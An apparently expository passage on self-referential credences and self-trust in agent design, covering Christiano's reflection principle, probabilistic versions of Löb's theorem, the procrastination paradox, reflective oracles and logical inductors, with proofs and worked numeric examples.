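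The principle also covers sentences that mention P, such as G, which is true exactly when the agent's credence in G is below 0.3. If that credence were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this, and its credence in G would be 1. If it were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and its credence would be 0. So its credence must be exactly 0.3. The principle then makes the agent certain that its credence is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but leaves it unsure whether the credence is below 0.3. The agent assigns probability 0.3 to the credence being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its not being below, which matches its credence of 0.3 in G.

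An agent that satisfies the principle can be slightly wrong about itself. Let H be the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1". If the agent's credence in H were below 1, it would be certain of this and therefore certain of H, so its credence must be 1. But then it is certain that its credence is below 1, which is false. For any positive margin, it is also certain that its credence is within that margin of 1, so the error is smaller than any positive number. Because of H, the principle also can't be an "if and only if".

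A reader of the draft worried that if the principle's implication ran in only one direction, an agent would believe too many statements about its credences. One of the authors replied that a near-converse follows: if the agent gives any positive probability to its credence lying between a and b inclusive, then the credence does lie in that range. Otherwise, the principle would have made the agent certain that its credence lay outside it. Only exact statements are lost, and the author compared this to programming, where it is unwise to test whether two computed decimals are exactly equal.

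Precise self-knowledge of this kind doesn't guarantee ε-trust as defined earlier. Suppose a successor has the same credences as the present agent. If the successor's credence in G is just below 0.3, then G is true, so the present agent's credence in G conditional on that fact is 1, about 0.7 higher than the successor's. Conditional only on the successor's credence being between 0.29 and 0.31, the present agent's credence in G is 0.3, as it should be. So a trust condition for such agents has to use ranges, and it can still fail if a range ends exactly at the threshold in a paradoxical sentence.

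### Why such credences exist

For G alone, a graph is enough to show that a solution exists. It plots, for each possible credence x, the credence in G that an agent would have if it described x correctly. This is 1 for x below 0.3 and 0 for x above 0.3. At x = 0.3, the agent only has to be certain that the credence is very close to 0.3, so it can have any credence in G from 0 to 1, and the graph has a vertical line there. The diagonal, where the two credences are equal, crosses this line at height 0.3, which gives the solution. With exact self-knowledge, the vertical line would shrink to a single point at height 0, and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting the graph.

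The general proof does the same for all sentences at once:

1. Take the set of all coherent credence functions that give the agent's axioms probability 1. This set is not empty. It contains every weighted average of its members, and it is *compact*, a technical condition that stops sequences from escaping it.
2. For each function P in the set, list every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b.
3. Let f(P) be the set of all functions Q that give probability 1 to everything on the list. Such a Q describes P correctly, though it may not describe itself correctly.
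4. Show that f(P) is never empty, that it contains all weighted averages of its members, and that f has a *closed graph*. This means that if functions P₁, P₂, … approach P, and matching functions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, then Q belongs to f(P).
5. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P then belongs to f(P). This P describes itself correctly.

The fourth step depends on the strict inequalities. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, Qₙ gives probability 1 to the statement that the credence in φ lies between a and b, and so does the limit Q. The step would fail if exact self-knowledge were required. For example, if the values of Pₙ(φ) are 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on, every Qₙ can give probability 1 to the statement that the credence is below 0.3. Their limit then does too, although the limiting credence is exactly 0.3.

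Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but provides no algorithm for finding one. Yudkowsky therefore did not claim that the Löbian obstacle was solved, which would take a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. He recounts that the group spent a week at a workshop proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea couldn't work, and found the version that worked a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

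### What the agent can't assert about itself

An agent can satisfy the principle, but it can't be certain that it does. H shows why, assuming the agent knows that it gives equivalent sentences equal credence. The agent is certain that its credence in H is below 1. If it were also certain of the principle, it would be certain that it gives credence 1 to "my credence in H is below 1". That sentence is equivalent to H, so the agent would also be certain that its credence in H is 1, which contradicts its certainty that the credence is below 1. This is a problem for handoffs, because an agent that builds a successor of its own design would like to know that the successor's self-knowledge is reliable.

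Allowing a fixed margin recovers part of what is lost. With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent can be certain of every instance of the weaker statement "if my credence in φ is between a and b, then I am more than 99% sure that it is between a − 0.01 and b + 0.01". If the agent gave some probability to an exception, it would also give some probability to its credence in φ being between a and b. By the near-converse, its credence would then really be in that range, endpoints included. The principle would make the agent certain that its credence is in the wider range, and a second application would make it certain that it is more than 99% sure of this. The exception would then have probability zero, which contradicts the assumption. However, the argument covers each sentence and range separately, and doesn't make the agent certain of a single law about all of them.

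Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, find a similar limit. They start with the usual rules for finite probabilities and a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1. Adding the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1" makes the system inconsistent. So does adding "if φ has probability below 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability below 1". Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the first axiom may still be true of particular credences. The contradiction arises because the rule about proofs gives every axiom probability 1.

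They also show that no consistent extension of their system can prove that everything it proves has probability 1. If it could, it could refute a suitable self-referential sentence, prove that the sentence has probability 0 and is therefore unprovable, and so prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. They leave open whether a consistent system could prove the conditional version, that each statement has probability 1 *given* that the system proves it. That version is closer to what an agent needs when it relies on a successor's proofs.

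### Löb's proof with error terms

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem still holds when "the system proves φ" is replaced by "the system's credence in φ is high". Under the probabilistic version, a system that proves "if the system's credence in φ is at least t, then φ", for some t above zero, would also prove φ. Armstrong checked the three rules used in the original proof and allowed small errors where probabilities seemed to require them.

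| Rule in Löb's proof | Probabilistic version |
|---|---|
| If T proves φ, it proves that φ is provable | If the system proves φ, it proves that its credence in φ is as close to 1 as one likes |
| If φ is provable, it is provable that φ is provable | If the credence in φ is at least t, the system is almost certain that it is at least t − f, for any f above zero |
| If φ → ψ and φ are provable, so is ψ | If the credence in φ → ψ is at least 1 − a and the credence in φ at least 1 − b, the credence in ψ is at least 1 − a − b |

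Suppose the system proves "if my credence in φ is at least 0.9, then φ". As in Löb's proof, build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if my credence in L is at least 0.95, then φ". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the credence in L is at least 0.951.
2. L is equivalent to the conditional, so the credence in "if my credence in L is at least 0.95, then φ" is also at least 0.951, minus a tiny error.
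3. By the second rule with f = 0.001, the system is almost certain that its credence in L is at least 0.95.
4. By the third rule, its credence in φ is at least 0.951 minus two tiny errors, which is still above 0.9.
5. By the original assumption, φ is true.

The system has now proved that if its credence in L is at least 0.951, then φ. In Löb's proof, the matching result is equivalent to L, so the system proves L and from it φ. Here L has the threshold 0.95, and the result doesn't cover credences between 0.95 and 0.951, so the proof stops. The tiny errors in steps 2 and 4 don't matter, because the gap between 0.9 and 0.95 is more than large enough to allow for them. Only the error f blocks the proof. It can be arbitrarily small, but if it were zero, the rest of Löb's argument would work.

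Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the probabilistic Löb theorem, since another proof of it might still have existed. Let F be a contradiction such as "0 = 1". The system proves that F is false, so it proves that its credence in not-F is at least 0.99. If it can also prove that its credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1, it proves that its credence in F is at most 0.01. This refutes "my credence in F is at least 0.5", and a false condition implies anything, so the system proves "if my credence in F is at least 0.5, then F". The probabilistic Löb theorem would then require it to prove F. This argument fails for a proof-based system, because by Gödel's theorem such a system can't prove that it never proves "0 = 1".

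Armstrong left one special case open, in which *any* positive credence in A implies A. He didn't consider this a serious flaw, since a credence above zero is a very weak condition.

The counterexample removes a barrier, but it relies on a statement that the system has already refuted. For an ordinary prediction, such as "the parcels will arrive by noon", an agent shouldn't accept "if my credence is at least 0.9, then it is true", because up to one in ten predictions held with that credence should fail. The agent needs a rule for how much to rely on a credence of 0.9. It would also need credences that are both well defined and computable, which nobody had in 2013.

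Losing Löb's theorem also removes a tool for proving that programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. Demski's post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proposes a substitute that works with probabilities. Here □x means "the credence in x is above c", for a fixed c such as 0.9. The lemma states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Since x implies □x → x, the credence in □x → x is at least as high as the credence in x. So □x implies □(□x → x), which by assumption implies x. The system has thus proved □x → x and is therefore certain of it, so a second use of the assumption gives x. Errors don't accumulate, because the proof never combines two uncertain statements and keeps the same threshold throughout. Demski wasn't sure that his probability axioms were consistent for sentences that mention P. Cieśliński and colleagues show that their basic system, which contains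 the two rules this proof uses, is consistent.

### Averages instead of thresholds

An agent that can't be certain it satisfies Christiano's principle might settle for a weaker one. Let f be a quantity with known limits, such as a utility between 0 and 100. The weaker principle is

E[E[f]] = E[f],

where the inner E is the agent's symbol for its own expectation. The agent's average guess at its own estimate has to equal that estimate. Individual guesses can be much too high or too low, as long as they balance.

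G is easier to handle under this principle. An agent can have a credence of 0.5 in G if it thinks that its credence is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. G is true in the first case and false in the second, so the agent should give it a credence of 0.5, which is also the average of 0.1 and 0.9. Any credence from about 0.23 to just under 0.59 can satisfy the principle similarly. Thresholds cause a paradox because even a tiny increase in credence past 0.3 makes G false. An average, however, changes only slightly when the estimates do, and errors in opposite directions can offset each other.

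Christiano asked whether an agent could satisfy this weaker principle and also be certain that it does. According to a proof later posted on a research forum, it can, for quantities that the agent's axioms define uniquely and keep within limits. Its author said the proof had not yet been vetted, and credited Sam Eisenstat with finding a significant gap in an earlier version.

This proof also uses Kakutani's theorem. It starts from arbitrary estimates F, which may violate the principle, and must show that some agent can describe F correctly while still giving some credence to the principle. If F violates the principle, an agent that had to describe F exactly would be certain that the principle fails. But the description only has to match F on average, so the agent can mix two descriptions. Suppose F estimates some quantity between 0 and 1 at 0.5, while nearby estimates that satisfy the principle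 put it at 0.4. The agent can give a probability of 0.9 to having the nearby estimates and 0.1 to having others that put the quantity at 1.4. The average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.5, which matches F, and the agent is at least 90% sure that its estimates satisfy the principle.

The proof starts from axioms loose enough to allow absurd estimates, such as 1.4 for a quantity that can't exceed 1. As F comes closer to satisfying the principle, the agent must become more confident in it. At the fixed point, the estimates satisfy the principle and the agent is certain that they do.

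Like the averaged form of van Fraassen's Reflection, this principle permits errors that matter for decisions. The agent that thinks its credence in G is either 0.1 or 0.9 can't tell which side of an even bet on G it would take.

### Expected utility of an action the agent won't take

Readers of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* soon had problems using Christiano's credences to make decisions. In one example, G is the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.1", so the agent's credence in G is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Option B pays 5.

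Suppose the agent rates each option by the payoff it expects *given* that it takes that option, and is already certain that it will take B. The probability of taking A is then zero or indistinguishable from zero, so the principle doesn't limit the agent's credence in G given A. If that credence is above 0.5, the agent rates A below B, takes B as it expected to, and gives up 4 points. Its credences are coherent and satisfy the principle throughout.

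One reader suggested that the agent instead calculate each option's payoff directly from the description of the problem, which gives 9 for A. Agents that choose this way in a game reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. But they would also defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even against an identical agent, and the reader hoped for a theory that avoided this.

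### A task with no deadline

Trust between successors can also fail when every agent's credences agree. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent has to get a button pressed, and any day will do. Each day's agent can press the button or leave it to the next day's agent, which has the same goal and design. An agent that relies on proofs leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone after proving that a later agent will press it. If tomorrow's proofs are sound, the button gets pressed either way, so today's agent doesn't press it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

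In a note from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a related theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. If every system in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then each system's theorems can all be true only in a *nonstandard model*, a number system with extra, infinitely large numbers after 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, "someone presses the button on some day" can be true even if nobody presses it on any ordinary day. The infinite series of systems in the 2013 draft on tiling agents had this defect, which is why its first member could prove set theory inconsistent.

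Probabilities don't remove the procrastination paradox. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces a paper on self-reference in self-improving agents, mentions a short technical report by Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. To see how the paradox arises for Christiano's credences, suppose that all the agents share the same credences, which satisfy his principle, and that each agent presses the button only if its credence that a later agent will press it is below 0.99.

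Suppose that for some day n, the agents' credence that someone will press the button on day n or later is below 0.99. Their credence that someone will press it after day n can't be higher, so it is also below 0.99, and agent n will press the button. By Christiano's principle, the agents are certain that their credence that someone will press after day n is below 0.99, so they are certain that agent n will press. But then their credence that someone will press on day n or later is 1, which contradicts the assumption. This credence is therefore at least 0.99 for every day n, so no agent ever presses the button, although each is at least 99% sure that a later agent will.

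The argument still holds if the threshold is raised to 0.999999, but a deadline changes the outcome. If day 100 is the last day, agent 100 has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents are right to leave it to agent 100. Without a last day, each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's, and no agent ever has to act.

Preferring earlier results also works. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button today is worth 100 points, while having someone press it tomorrow is worth 90. But the bounds of Tětek and colleagues show that discounting can also let a small loss today grow into a large one for later successors.

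Some readers doubted that the paradox matters, since no real agent has infinitely many successors. The usual answer is that a person sees immediately that someone has to press the button, so a theory that misses this leaves out part of good reasoning. According to the abstract that MIRI printed, at least in one model based on formal logic, naive designs either let an agent put off an important task forever or stop it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. The paper offers only partial solutions.

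*Reflective oracles*, a later construction that grew out of Christiano's logic, have the same weakness. Such an oracle answers questions like "does this program output 1 with probability above 0.3?", even about programs that consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly 0.3, it may answer at random. A program that asks this about itself and outputs 1 only if the answer is "no" will output 1 with probability 0.3, because the oracle answers "yes" 70% of the time. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* applies the oracle to the button. By an argument like the one above, the oracle must give probability 1 to someone pressing the button on day n or later, for every n. But this doesn't restrict what any single agent does, so the agents can consistently never press the button.

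### Whether the logical obstacle mattered

One critic thought that researchers had overrated the logical obstacle from the start. The critic argued that people predict their own future behavior without a theory of self-referential probability, and that nobody had explained why an AI would need one. Programmers also routinely use *program analyzers*, which prove facts about programs, even though no analyzer can settle every question about every program. An analyzer may show that a program meets a specification or that it doesn't, or it may return an inconclusive result. It can also analyze its own code.

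A defender of the research replied that analyzers avoid Löb's theorem only because their task is so limited. He had written one that lists the types of data that could be present after each instruction, to check that a program never reads one type where it expects another. He had thought of that method, and the analyzer only filled in the details, so it never had to conclude that everything it could prove was true. An agent that invents its own methods of proof, and judges a successor by how the successor reasons, does need a conclusion of that kind.

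People do seem to have general reasoning ability and trust it. The defender argued that they avoid the obstacle because they don't rely on formal proof alone, and might reject a valid-looking proof of an absurd claim. But nobody understands how people do this well enough to write a program that does it, and he hoped Christiano's approach might lead to one.

An analyzer can show, for example, that a program will never modify certain parts of itself. But like the earlier suggestion that an agent stick to easily verified rewrites, this helps little with distant successors. The reply is also incomplete because Christiano's theorem provides no way to compute the credences.

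## Self-trust learned by logical inductors, 2016

Christiano's theorem shows that credences with accurate self-knowledge exist, but gives no way to compute them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that computes credences in mathematical sentences and revises them every day. In the long run, the errors in its credences about its own present and future credences shrink to zero. This follows from a single requirement, and any sequence of credences that meets it is called a *logical inductor*.

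The algorithm works alongside a slow *deductive process*, which adds to a list of proved theorems each day. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The algorithm has to give sensible credences to sentences that the process hasn't reached yet, such as a claim about the best order for delivering forty parcels.

### A market in mathematical sentences

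Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the credence in φ is 0.7, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 70 cents.

The *traders* in this market are programs. Each day, a trader decides how many shares to buy or sell based on all prices up to and including that day's. It must be *efficiently computable*, which means that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't make it jump from buying to selling.

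A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. Its holdings on a given day have one value for each assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far allow. If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the process had proved the sentence, gain 50 cents a day without further risk.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the process then proves that at least one of φ and ψ is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence has a proof.

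The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. This is weaker than immunity to Dutch books. A bookie who knows even one mathematical fact that an agent doesn't can make a Dutch book against it, so only a logically omniscient agent is completely safe. A logical inductor may lose money to a trader, but only a limited amount if the trader has limited computing power and can afford only limited losses.

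The criterion forces prices to reflect any pattern an efficient trader could use. Suppose a program writes down one theorem a day, each much harder to prove than the last. A trader could buy a share in the day's theorem whenever it cost less than 99 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat. If such prices kept occurring, the trader would gain at least a cent each time and eventually exploit the market. So the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach $1, however long its proof takes. Where there is no pattern to find, prices approach the observed frequency. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the inductor's credence that a particular one is a 7 approaches 0.1 until it has time to compute that digit.

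An inductor can also learn to rely on its own proof system T, provided T is consistent. For any computable function f, its credence on day n that T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1. The inductor doesn't have to prove this in general, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. Its credence that T has no proof of a contradiction of any length stays below 1, even in the limit. An inductor can learn the same about a consistent system stronger than T, which the proof-based agents of 2013 couldn't approve. In both cases it learns to trust only the system's consistency, and a consistent system can still prove false statements.

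### How the algorithm sets prices

The prices depend on the trades, which depend on the prices. If traders could react abruptly to the price, some sentences would have no workable price. For the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", traders would all want to buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price. With continuous strategies, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. For example, a trader that orders 10 × (0.6 − price) shares orders no shares at 60 cents.

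The algorithm uses this fact in three steps:

1. It gives each trader several budgets and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget allows.
2. It combines the traders into one. The kth trader on its list, with a budget of b dollars, gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and on day n only the first n traders take part. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
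3. It chooses prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

The third step uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. Christiano's proof had to treat all sentences at once, but here each day's trades involve only finitely many sentences, so a program can try one list of fractions after another until it finds prices that are close enough.

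The combined trader's total gain stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, so neither it nor any of the traders in it exploits the market.

### Introspection and paradoxical sentences

The algorithm is a program, so statements about its credences are mathematical sentences, and it assigns credences to them too. Pₙ(φ) denotes its credence in φ on day n, and Eₙ denotes its expectation on day n. The theorems concern a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down efficiently, and they describe how the algorithm treats φₙ on day n as n grows. A ≈ B means that the difference between A and B shrinks to zero as n grows.

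The *introspection* theorem concerns present credences. Take lower limits aₙ, upper limits bₙ and margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, which also shrink to zero, such that:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the credence in "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, that credence is below εₙ.

In the first case, Christiano's principle required certainty for any credence strictly inside the range. The inductor becomes only nearly certain, and the theorem gives no guarantee for credences within δₙ of an endpoint.

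Logical inductors can handle self-referential sentences. Let χₙ be the sentence "my credence in this sentence on day n is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.8, just as Christiano's principle gave the sentence G a credence of exactly 0.3. If the price Pₙ(χₙ) stayed noticeably below 80 cents, χₙ would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it stayed noticeably above, χₙ would be false and they would profit by selling. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and by an efficient test the chance that it is below is about 80%.

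### No expected net update

The results about future credences use a *deferral function* f, which sends each day n to a later day f(n). The later day may be very distant, but a program must be able to compute f(n) in a time polynomial in f(n). The theorem of *no expected net update* is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)].

A logical inductor's credence today is close to the credence it expects, on average, to have later. This is the averaged form of van Fraassen's Reflection, extended to the results of thinking, such as the overnight parcel calculation, for which the Bayesian argument didn't work.

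An agent that expects to overreact can still satisfy the averaged form, as with the agent that would treat a 60% reliable weather report as 80% reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger version:

Eₙ[Xₙ × w_f(n)] ≈ Eₙ[E_f(n)[Xₙ] × w_f(n)].

Here Xₙ is any quantity between 0 and 1, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n). The weight picks out the situations in which the two estimates must agree. If X is 1 for a storm and 0 otherwise, and w picks out a later credence of 0.8, the overreacting agent fails this condition just as it fails schema 7.22. A logical inductor can't keep making this kind of error about a sequence of mathematical sentences.

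### The self-trust theorem

The *self-trust* theorem applies this idea to a threshold. It needs a softened way of stating that one number x is above another number y:

Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y; (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ; and 1 if x > y + δ.

With y = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, this *indicator* is 0 for credences up to 0.8, rises steadily between 0.80 and 0.81, and is 1 above that. Write 1(φ) for the quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is then

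Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)].

The symbol ≳ means that the left side is at least the right side, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The widths δₙ are positive fractions that a program can compute efficiently. The thresholds pₙ may also depend continuously on the prices up to day n.

Suppose that each day brings a new list of parcels, and φₙ is the sentence "the shortest route for list n is under 300 km". On day 1,000, the inductor has a credence of 0.41 in the sentence about that day's list. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to having a credence of 0.9 in that same sentence by day 1,000,000, and a probability of 0.7 to having a credence of 0.2, which averages 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8 and a width of 0.01, the indicator will be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 0.3. Ignoring the error, the theorem requires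 a credence of at least 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 that the sentence is true and the indicator is 1.

Dividing 0.24 by 0.3 gives 0.8, so if today's inductor learns only that its later credence will exceed 0.8, its credence should rise from 0.41 to at least 0.8. The stronger version of the no-update theorem gives 0.9 here, because the later credence will be 0.9 whenever it exceeds the threshold.

The error matters more when the condition is unlikely. Suppose the left side falls short by 0.003. If the condition has probability 0.3, the conditional credence is still at least (0.24 − 0.003)/0.3 = 0.79. If the probability is only 0.01, the bound falls to (0.008 − 0.003)/0.01 = 0.5.

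### Why the threshold has to be soft

A sharp threshold would bring back the paradox. Let φₙ be the sentence "my credence in this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so today's credence in φₙ conditional on that should be 0. But a theorem with a sharp threshold would require this conditional credence to be at least 0.5.

The soft threshold gives hardly any weight to the cases that cause this conflict. The later credence will be extremely close to 0.5. If it is 0.500001, the threshold is 0.5 and the width is 0.01, the indicator is only 0.0001, so both sides of the inequality are almost zero. If the threshold is 0.48, the indicator is 1 whether the later credence is just above or just below 0.5, and today's credence in φₙ is about 0.5, which is more than the required 0.48. The soft indicator therefore avoids the problem with sharp-ended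 ranges, which failed when an end fell exactly on the threshold in a paradoxical sentence.

### A trader that profits if self-trust fails

The theorem's connection to the market is easiest to see by supposing that the theorem fails. Take a threshold of 0.8 and two contracts. The *condition contract* pays the value of the indicator. The *joint contract* pays the same amount, but only if φₙ is true. In the actual market, a trader can approximate these contracts with bundles of shares. Suppose that on day n the condition contract costs 30 cents and the joint contract only 20 cents, although self-trust requires about 24.

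A trader buys one joint contract for 20 cents and sells 0.8 of a condition contract for 24 cents, which leaves it with 4 cents. What it does on day f(n) depends on the price of φₙ:

- If the price is 80 cents or less, both contracts are worthless and the trader keeps its 4 cents.
- If the price is 90 cents, the joint contract is worth as much as a share in φₙ. The trader sells a share for 90 cents and owes 80, so it gains 14 cents altogether.
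- If the price is 80.5 cents, the indicator is 0.5. The trader sells half a share for 40.25 cents and owes 40, for a total gain of 4.25 cents.

The trader gains at least 4 cents in every case, whether or not φₙ is true. It limits its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle each deal before starting the next. If the inductor made this mistake infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. With a sharp threshold, the trader would have to sell a whole share at any price just above 80 cents and nothing at 80, which the continuity rule forbids.

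Garrabrant and colleagues' own proof uses their earlier theorems. On day f(n), the inductor's estimate of its current credence in φₙ is almost exact, so its estimate for the joint contract is at least pₙ times its estimate for the condition contract, apart from a small error. They then apply *preemptive learning*, the theorem that if an inductor's estimates will always come to satisfy such an inequality, they eventually do so by day n.

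### Comparison with schema 7.22 and Trust

Parts of the self-trust theorem correspond to Schema 7.22, the draft's proposal for when an agent may adopt a successor's credences, and to Dorst's Trust, a rule for deferring to an expert.

| | Schema 7.22 | Trust, simple form | Self-trust theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose credence | A successor's | An expert's | The inductor's own on day f(n) |
| Condition | It is exactly p | It is at least t | It is above p, with a soft threshold |
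| Requirement | P(φ and condition) = p × P(condition) | Credence in φ given the condition is at least t | E[1(φ) × indicator] is at least p × E[indicator], apart from a vanishing error |
| Scope | Every sentence and every p | Every statement and every t | Efficiently computable sequences, as n grows |
| Status | A proposal without a working agent | A standard for deference | A theorem about every logical inductor |

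The theorem compares two products, as the schema does. Like Trust, it gives only a lower bound, but applying it to the negation of φₙ gives an upper bound. It doesn't cover conditional credences, which Trust in its full form does.

The stronger no-update theorem comes closer to the schema's equality. If a weight w is positive only when the later credence is between 0.79 and 0.81, today's credence in φₙ, weighted by w, must also lie between 0.79 and 0.81, apart from an error. If the theorem's error is η and the expected value of w is q, this amounts to ε-trust for that range with ε = 0.01 + η/q. For example, ε is 0.02 when η = 0.003 and q = 0.3.

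The same theorem covers comparisons between options. Let X be the value of the pass minus the value of the coast, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let w be a soft indicator that the later estimate favors the pass. Given w, today's inductor also expects the pass to be at least about as good as the coast. This is an approximate form of what Dorst and colleagues' Total Trust requires for two options. A tolerant version of Total Trust also needs a limit on the stakes, which the limit on X provides. If the values can differ by 100 points instead of 1, the error is 100 times as large.

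Neither theorem covers a successor that runs a different algorithm. They don't cover hardware faults either, because P_f(n)(φₙ) is the number the program would produce if it ran correctly.

### No usable bound on the error

A theorem about what happens as the day number n grows does not guarantee an agent a tolerance of 0.01 on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its credences are changed on any finite number of days, so its credences on the first million days could be arbitrary.

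They also show that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long an inductor takes to become confident in it. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any ε and name a day after which the credence in φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ while checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the credence was ever at or below 1 − ε after the named day. If φ is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, the credence approaches a limit below 1, so the check will eventually fail for some ε. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for a system that can represent all computable functions. The argument rules out a computable bound that covers all sentences, but particular kinds of sentence might still have one.

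The algorithm's construction does limit how much any one trader can gain. The kth trader on the list gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars if it stays within a budget of b dollars. If the trader that profits from failures of self-trust is number 100 and has a budget of $1, its limit is almost 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. If it gains 4 cents from each failure, that limit allows about 2 × 10³² separate failures. The bound also doesn't limit how late the failures occur.

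A track record also doesn't reliably show how large the errors are. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on one distant digit of π. An agent that can't predict these digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But nearly all its predictions at 0.5 will have come true after a large group of true sentences, and nearly all will have failed after a larger group of false ones. An inductor's credences are guaranteed to match the long-run frequency of truth only if that frequency settles down. If the frequency keeps swinging, the credences are only guaranteed to come close to it again and again.

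Another obstacle is the algorithm's running time, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal". Before each day's trading, the algorithm checks every trader's budget against all the truth assignments that the proved theorems allow. With 100 independent sentences, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰. Restricting the market to traders that run in linear time would make the inductor faster, but it would learn fewer patterns, and some of the theorems about logical inductors would no longer apply to it.

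### Explicit bounds in related theories

Solomonoff induction, an older theory of prediction, does have explicit bounds on its total error. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by considering every program that might be producing the sequence and giving shorter programs more weight. If a program of k bits generates the sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong continuations add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit program, the first term is about 69. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) restates this bound and adds upper bounds on convergence rates for sequences in which only some bits follow a pattern, such as those in which every even bit repeats the one before it.

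*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) bounds the loss of a predictor that consults a reflective oracle. Over any number of steps, the predictor's total expected logarithmic loss exceeds that of a suitable comparison model by at most a constant. Logarithmic loss is larger when the predictor gives a lower probability to what actually happens. But no program can compute either kind of predictor exactly, and these bounds don't give a convergence rate for a logical inductor.

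Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts instead with a reasoner that can't solve a problem exactly in the time available. The reasoner treats the answer as random and estimates its expected value. Kosoy formalizes this with average-case complexity theory, which concerns how well algorithms perform over a probability distribution of inputs, and proves that such estimators exist in some cases and share many properties with ordinary probabilities.

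Averaging over inputs defines an error for each problem size, whereas the criterion for logical inductors only restricts what happens over an infinite sequence of days. But a small average error is a weaker guarantee than the ε that bounded the loss from a successor's choice. An estimator that is wrong by 1 on one input in a thousand and exact on the rest has an average error of 0.001, yet an agent that searches for the option with the highest estimate may find the inputs on which the estimator is wrong.

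### Estimates and the consequences of acting

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, even when its estimates are accurate. For example, it can't choose to spend tonight's computing time on the forty parcels instead of Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate decision-making program could consult an inductor and direct the computation.

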